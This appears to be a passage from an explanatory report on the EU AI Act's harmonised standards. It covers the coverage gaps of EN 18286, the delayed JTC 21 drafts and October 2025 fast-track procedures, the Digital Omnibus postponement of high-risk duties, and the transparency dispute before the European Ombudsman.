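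The omission of Article 17(2) mainly affects small companies. That paragraph lets a provider scale its quality management system to its size, as long as it keeps the rigour and protection that the Act requires. According to the draft's introduction, providers can take their size into account, but the table gives a small company no presumption that a reduced system is sufficient. The table also omits Article 17's special rules for financial institutions and for companies that already have quality management duties under other EU laws.

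Some of the draft's own clauses are missing from the table too, including those on quality policy, quality objectives, staff competence, nonconformities and periodic review. Several of these come from ISO/IEC 42001. A provider seeking the presumption still could not skip them, because clause 4.1, which is in the table, requires a quality management system that meets all the requirements of the document.

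It is also unclear whether the presumption of conformity covers Article 17. Article 40, as adopted in 2024, attaches the presumption for high-risk systems to the requirements in Section 2 of the relevant chapter (Articles 8 to 15), but Article 17 is in Section 3. JTC 21 followed the same division when it defined "essential requirements" in the draft, but listed Article 17 under that heading in Annex ZA. The Commission presumably thinks the presumption does cover Article 17, since it requested a quality management standard and has now cited it.

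### What a provider must still prove

The table includes only one of the Act's requirements for the AI system itself, technical documentation, and only in part. It omits the requirements on risk management, data quality, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

The company with the recruitment software could therefore follow EN 18286 in full and still have a poor product. Clause 8.4 would require the company to have procedures for testing the software. The presumption would cover the existence of those procedures, but not whether the software is accurate enough or whether its training data represented older applicants properly.

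Under clause 4.4.3 of the draft, the company can address these remaining requirements with other harmonised standards cited in the Official Journal, or with common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself. It records which requirements these cover. It can also use other standards or its own technical solution. JTC 21 gives the example of a company that makes AI-enabled fall detectors and bases its method on a detailed risk assessment of that use. A company that takes this route must document which requirements the harmonised standards and common specifications do not fully cover, justify the measures it has taken instead and supply "objective evidence" that it meets every requirement.

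JTC 21 plans to cover most of these subjects in separate standards: prEN 18228 for risk management, prEN 18284 for datasets, the two parts of prEN 18229 for logging, transparency, oversight, accuracy and robustness, and prEN 18282 for cybersecurity. These standards are late, and until the Commission cites them, a provider must itself supply much of the evidence on the subjects where test methods are hardest to standardise.

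The presumption shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, but they can still show that a provider's quality management system does not comply. It also lasts only while the Official Journal lists the standard. An authority that believes the recruitment software treats older applicants unfairly may not need to challenge the management system. It can investigate the data and the accuracy of the results directly, and EN 18286 gives the company no presumption on those points.

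## The late AI Act standards: faster procedures and postponed duties

CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, the first standard they finished for the AI Act, more than a year after the original deadline. The standards for the AI systems themselves were further behind. The delay led CEN and CENELEC to shorten their procedures in October 2025, and the EU cited it as one reason for postponing the main duties for high-risk systems.

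### Two requests and two deadlines

The European Commission made its first request in May 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, and set a deadline of April 2025. In the second quarter of 2025 it replaced that request with another, C(2025) 3871, and moved the deadline to August 2026. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in the same month, so standards delivered at the deadline would have left companies no time to adapt. By September 2025 JTC 21 expected to deliver its first standards only in the second half of 2026.

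JTC 21 presented this timetable to national officials in *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the European Union, 2025). It explained that the standards were technically complex and the first of their kind, that consensus took time, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard. The European Commission saw other problems when about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. It later told the European Ombudsman that the main issues were how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Immature test methods were therefore at most part of the reason for the delay.

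The first deadline was also optimistic. It allowed less than two years, whereas the Commission estimates that a standard takes six years on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). EN 18286 missed the deadline but was still faster than average, taking a little over three years from the first request to adoption.

The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) edits and which covers the committee's work, described most of the remaining drafts as they stood in November 2025.

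| Subject | Document | Stage in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Working group still examining requests to reconsider the clause on the risk management process |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229-1 | New scope approved, drafting under way |
| Logging | ISO/IEC 24970 | International enquiry ballot due to open on 18 November |
| Accuracy and robustness | prEN 18229-2 | New scope approved, drafting under way |
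| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Working draft expected in December |
| Bias | Standard on concepts, measures and requirements | Working draft expected in December |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | With the committee's leadership and the Commission for preview before enquiry |
| Conformity assessment | Planned framework standard | In development |

CEN and CENELEC had approved none of these drafts before June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026).

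The order in which the drafts advanced partly matches the doubts about AI test methods. The quality management standard, which covers company procedures, came first, and the drafts on datasets and bias, where measurement matters most, were among the least advanced. But risk management is also largely a procedure, and its working group was still arguing over the text a month after the quality management draft was ready.

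JTC 21 also approved a proposal for a Technical Report describing the kinds of requirements companies could expect. According to ETUC, the report was meant to reduce the impact of late publication, so the choice of document type is not evidence of how good or bad the methods are.

### The October 2025 shortcuts

Normally the committee revises a draft in response to comments from the enquiry, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote on it. At a meeting on 14–16 October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC allowed exceptions to this procedure, hoping to have the standards available by the end of 2026.

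According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts, all already active in the committee, to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then receive each draft for "information and final comments" before the enquiry. Usually a working group writes and agrees on its own text. The group responsible for EN 18286, for example, had agreed unanimously on its draft on 14 October. Under the new arrangement, the other members can comment on a draft, but CEN and CENELEC do not say that they must agree to it.

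The boards also allowed JTC 21 to publish a standard without a formal vote if the enquiry result was positive. The committee would deal with the comments in the next version, which it would start immediately after publication. This removes the second ballot and, more importantly, the corrections the committee would have made before it.

When ISO and IEC skip their final ballot, the committee wants no technical changes, so a second vote would be on the same content and little is lost by omitting it. The European exception, however, applies even if the comments have revealed faults.

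Suppose the draft on bias requires companies to compare error rates for men and women but leaves out age, and ten countries point this out while voting yes. Under ISO's rule, the committee would have to hold another ballot to add age. Under the October measures, CEN and CENELEC could publish the draft unchanged and add age later. Until then, a company could follow the standard without checking how its recruitment software treats older applicants. A country that wanted age added before publication would have to vote against the whole draft.

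The Commission could refuse to cite such a standard. Member States and the European Parliament can also object formally after citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference. These checks concern whether a standard meets the legal requirements. The Commission says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets them.

### Objections from inside the committee

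Several members of JTC 21 warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, the law firm CMS reported in *Speed vs Safety* (2025). Critics objected to both the smaller drafting group and the compressed stages, and drafters argued that the process was likely to seriously harm standardisation. According to ETUC, the committee's chair responded with an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account.

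CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that they had consulted their institutional partners and the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small companies and environmental interests. They added that the working groups would see every draft and that the enquiry would remain open to everyone.

The reply is more convincing about access than about influence. Anyone can still send comments through a national body, but if the formal vote is skipped, those comments cannot improve the version that companies will use first. This matters more the longer JTC 21 takes to produce the next version, and its record on deadlines is not encouraging.

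JTC 21 seems not to have skipped the formal vote on EN 18286, since iTeh's catalogue records one and the committee changed the scope before publication. The enquiry was due to end on 22 January 2026, about 20 weeks before the vote closed, so skipping the vote could hardly have saved more time than that.

### The new dates

The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed the duties. The EU published it on 24 July 2026, nine days before most of them would have applied.

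| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product laws in Annex I, such as AI in medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the recitals, which explain the reasons for the law, the Parliament and Council blame the postponement on late standards, common specifications and other guidance, and on delays in setting up national authorities, without saying which mattered most. Even if the standards had been ready on time, the original date might still have been postponed, since some countries would have lacked an authority to enforce the rules.

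The Commission had proposed that the duties apply only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, and within six or 12 months of that decision. The Council and Parliament both rejected this in favour of fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Further delays in JTC 21 will therefore not postpone the duties automatically, although legislators could change the dates again.

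The recitals call on the Commission to have support for companies in place "in due time". They also call for further standardisation documents for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law. These documents are to build on harmonised standards already cited in the Official Journal, so they cannot be finished before the standards that are now late. The text calls for harmonised standards only "where appropriate", which leaves room for Technical Specifications and Technical Reports.

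The Omnibus also changed the law that the standards are meant to support. For example, it narrowed the definition of a safety component and extended a simplified way of meeting the quality management duty from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized companies. National bodies had approved EN 18286 only weeks earlier. A committee can finish a technically sound standard and still have to revise it because legislators have changed the law.

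Postponement has a lasting effect on the people the Act protects. If a company lawfully puts at least one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A later date means more systems can benefit from this exemption.

### Should the law wait for the standards?

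The Commission's rejected mechanism was the clearest version of the view that duties should wait for standards. Without standards, each company must decide for itself what counts as adequate accuracy, for example, and authorities in different countries may disagree with its decision. The Parliament and Council accepted much of this reasoning when they justified the postponement by citing the risk of higher costs and uneven application.

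The opposing argument is that standards are voluntary, so a company can comply with the Act without them. In November 2025, CMS also distinguished optional standards from mandatory law and advised clients to prepare for both. It recommended starting with data governance, risk management, transparency documents and bias testing, because later standards would then require only incremental changes. This advice is sensible for a company with its own experts, but less helpful to a small firm that was relying on a standard to specify which tests to run.

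The lack of a standard also affects who can assess some biometric systems. Under Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, a provider of a high-risk biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, can assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards or common specifications for the requirements on the system. If neither exists, or if the provider follows the standards only in part, it must pay an outside assessor, known as a notified body. EN 18286 does not solve this problem, because it mainly covers the provider's management system.

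The recruitment company, by contrast, can assess its own system whether or not standards exist, because Article 43 allows this for providers in the other areas listed in Annex III, including hiring. Without standards, these providers are less certain that their systems comply, but they don't need a notified body.

Outside assessment may be a reasonable safeguard for face recognition, and a missing standard does not make those systems less safe. But only assessors designated under the Act can carry it out, and the Omnibus also mentions delays in setting up the assessment system. A provider could need a certificate before there are enough bodies to issue one.

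### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 the civil society organisation Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It said that large companies dominated the writing of the standards and that the public could not see whom the experts represented. It asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, have consultants name their clients, and open up minutes and working documents.

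Its legal argument relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to them. The Commission answered that the second judgment does not apply to drafts or minutes, because a standard has legal effects only once the Official Journal has cited it. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public interest extended to documents from the drafting process.

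The two sides also disagreed about who takes part. The Commission cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This does not settle the matter, because the results are on CEN and CENELEC's internal platform and the Commission admits that it has no official statistics of its own. "Independents" could also include consultants, whose undisclosed clients were one of the complainant's main concerns.

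The Commission rejected the idea of applying the rules for its own expert groups, which bar people with conflicts of interest. Those rules would exclude the companies that make AI systems, and JTC 21 needs their technical knowledge. This is a good reason to let companies participate, but it does not justify keeping their experts' affiliations secret. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids participants to reveal one another's identity or affiliation without consent when they use information from outside the official minutes.

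Groups representing consumers, workers and small companies have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group that produced EN 18286. ANEC, the European consumer organisation for standards, has experts in every working group, and ETUC runs a task group on inclusiveness. The EU helps to pay for their standardisation work across all subjects, giving ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and ETUC €366,000. But a seat in a working group gives them less influence if a small drafting group writes the text.

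On 25 November 2026 the European Ombudsman closed the case without finding maladministration. According to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and its review before approval was meaningful. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more transparency and made several suggestions.

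### Substitutes for a standard

Under Article 41 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can adopt common specifications if, for example, the standards bodies miss their deadline or deliver a standard that does not comply with the Commission's request. It can do so only if the Official Journal lists no harmonised standard on the subject and is not expected to list one within a reasonable period. A system that follows a common specification gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard.

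The first condition is easy to meet for any standard that missed the August 2026 deadline. Showing that no standard will arrive within a reasonable period is harder while JTC 21 is still working on one. In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications because it valued committees' technical knowledge and consensus. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance is quicker to produce, but it gives no presumption of conformity.

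Common specifications would help most where experts know what to require but cannot agree, because the Commission could decide for them. They would help much less where nobody has a reliable test, because the Commission's officials would face the same technical problem as JTC 21 with fewer specialists to work on it.

General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, come under separate rules. Article 53 lets their providers use a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is available. A code does not need approval from national standards bodies, but the Omnibus confirms that it gives no presumption of conformity. It also covers only the duties for models, so it would not show that a recruitment system built on such a model meets the requirements for high-risk uses.

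In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new Standardisation Regulation, which would set clearer deadlines and cut the average development time for a standard to four years. Common specifications would remain a fallback. EUbusiness reports that companies could also use "interim deliverables" to support conformity while the full standards were being prepared. If the Parliament and Council agree, a document could gain some legal value in the EU before it had the support a European Standard needs.
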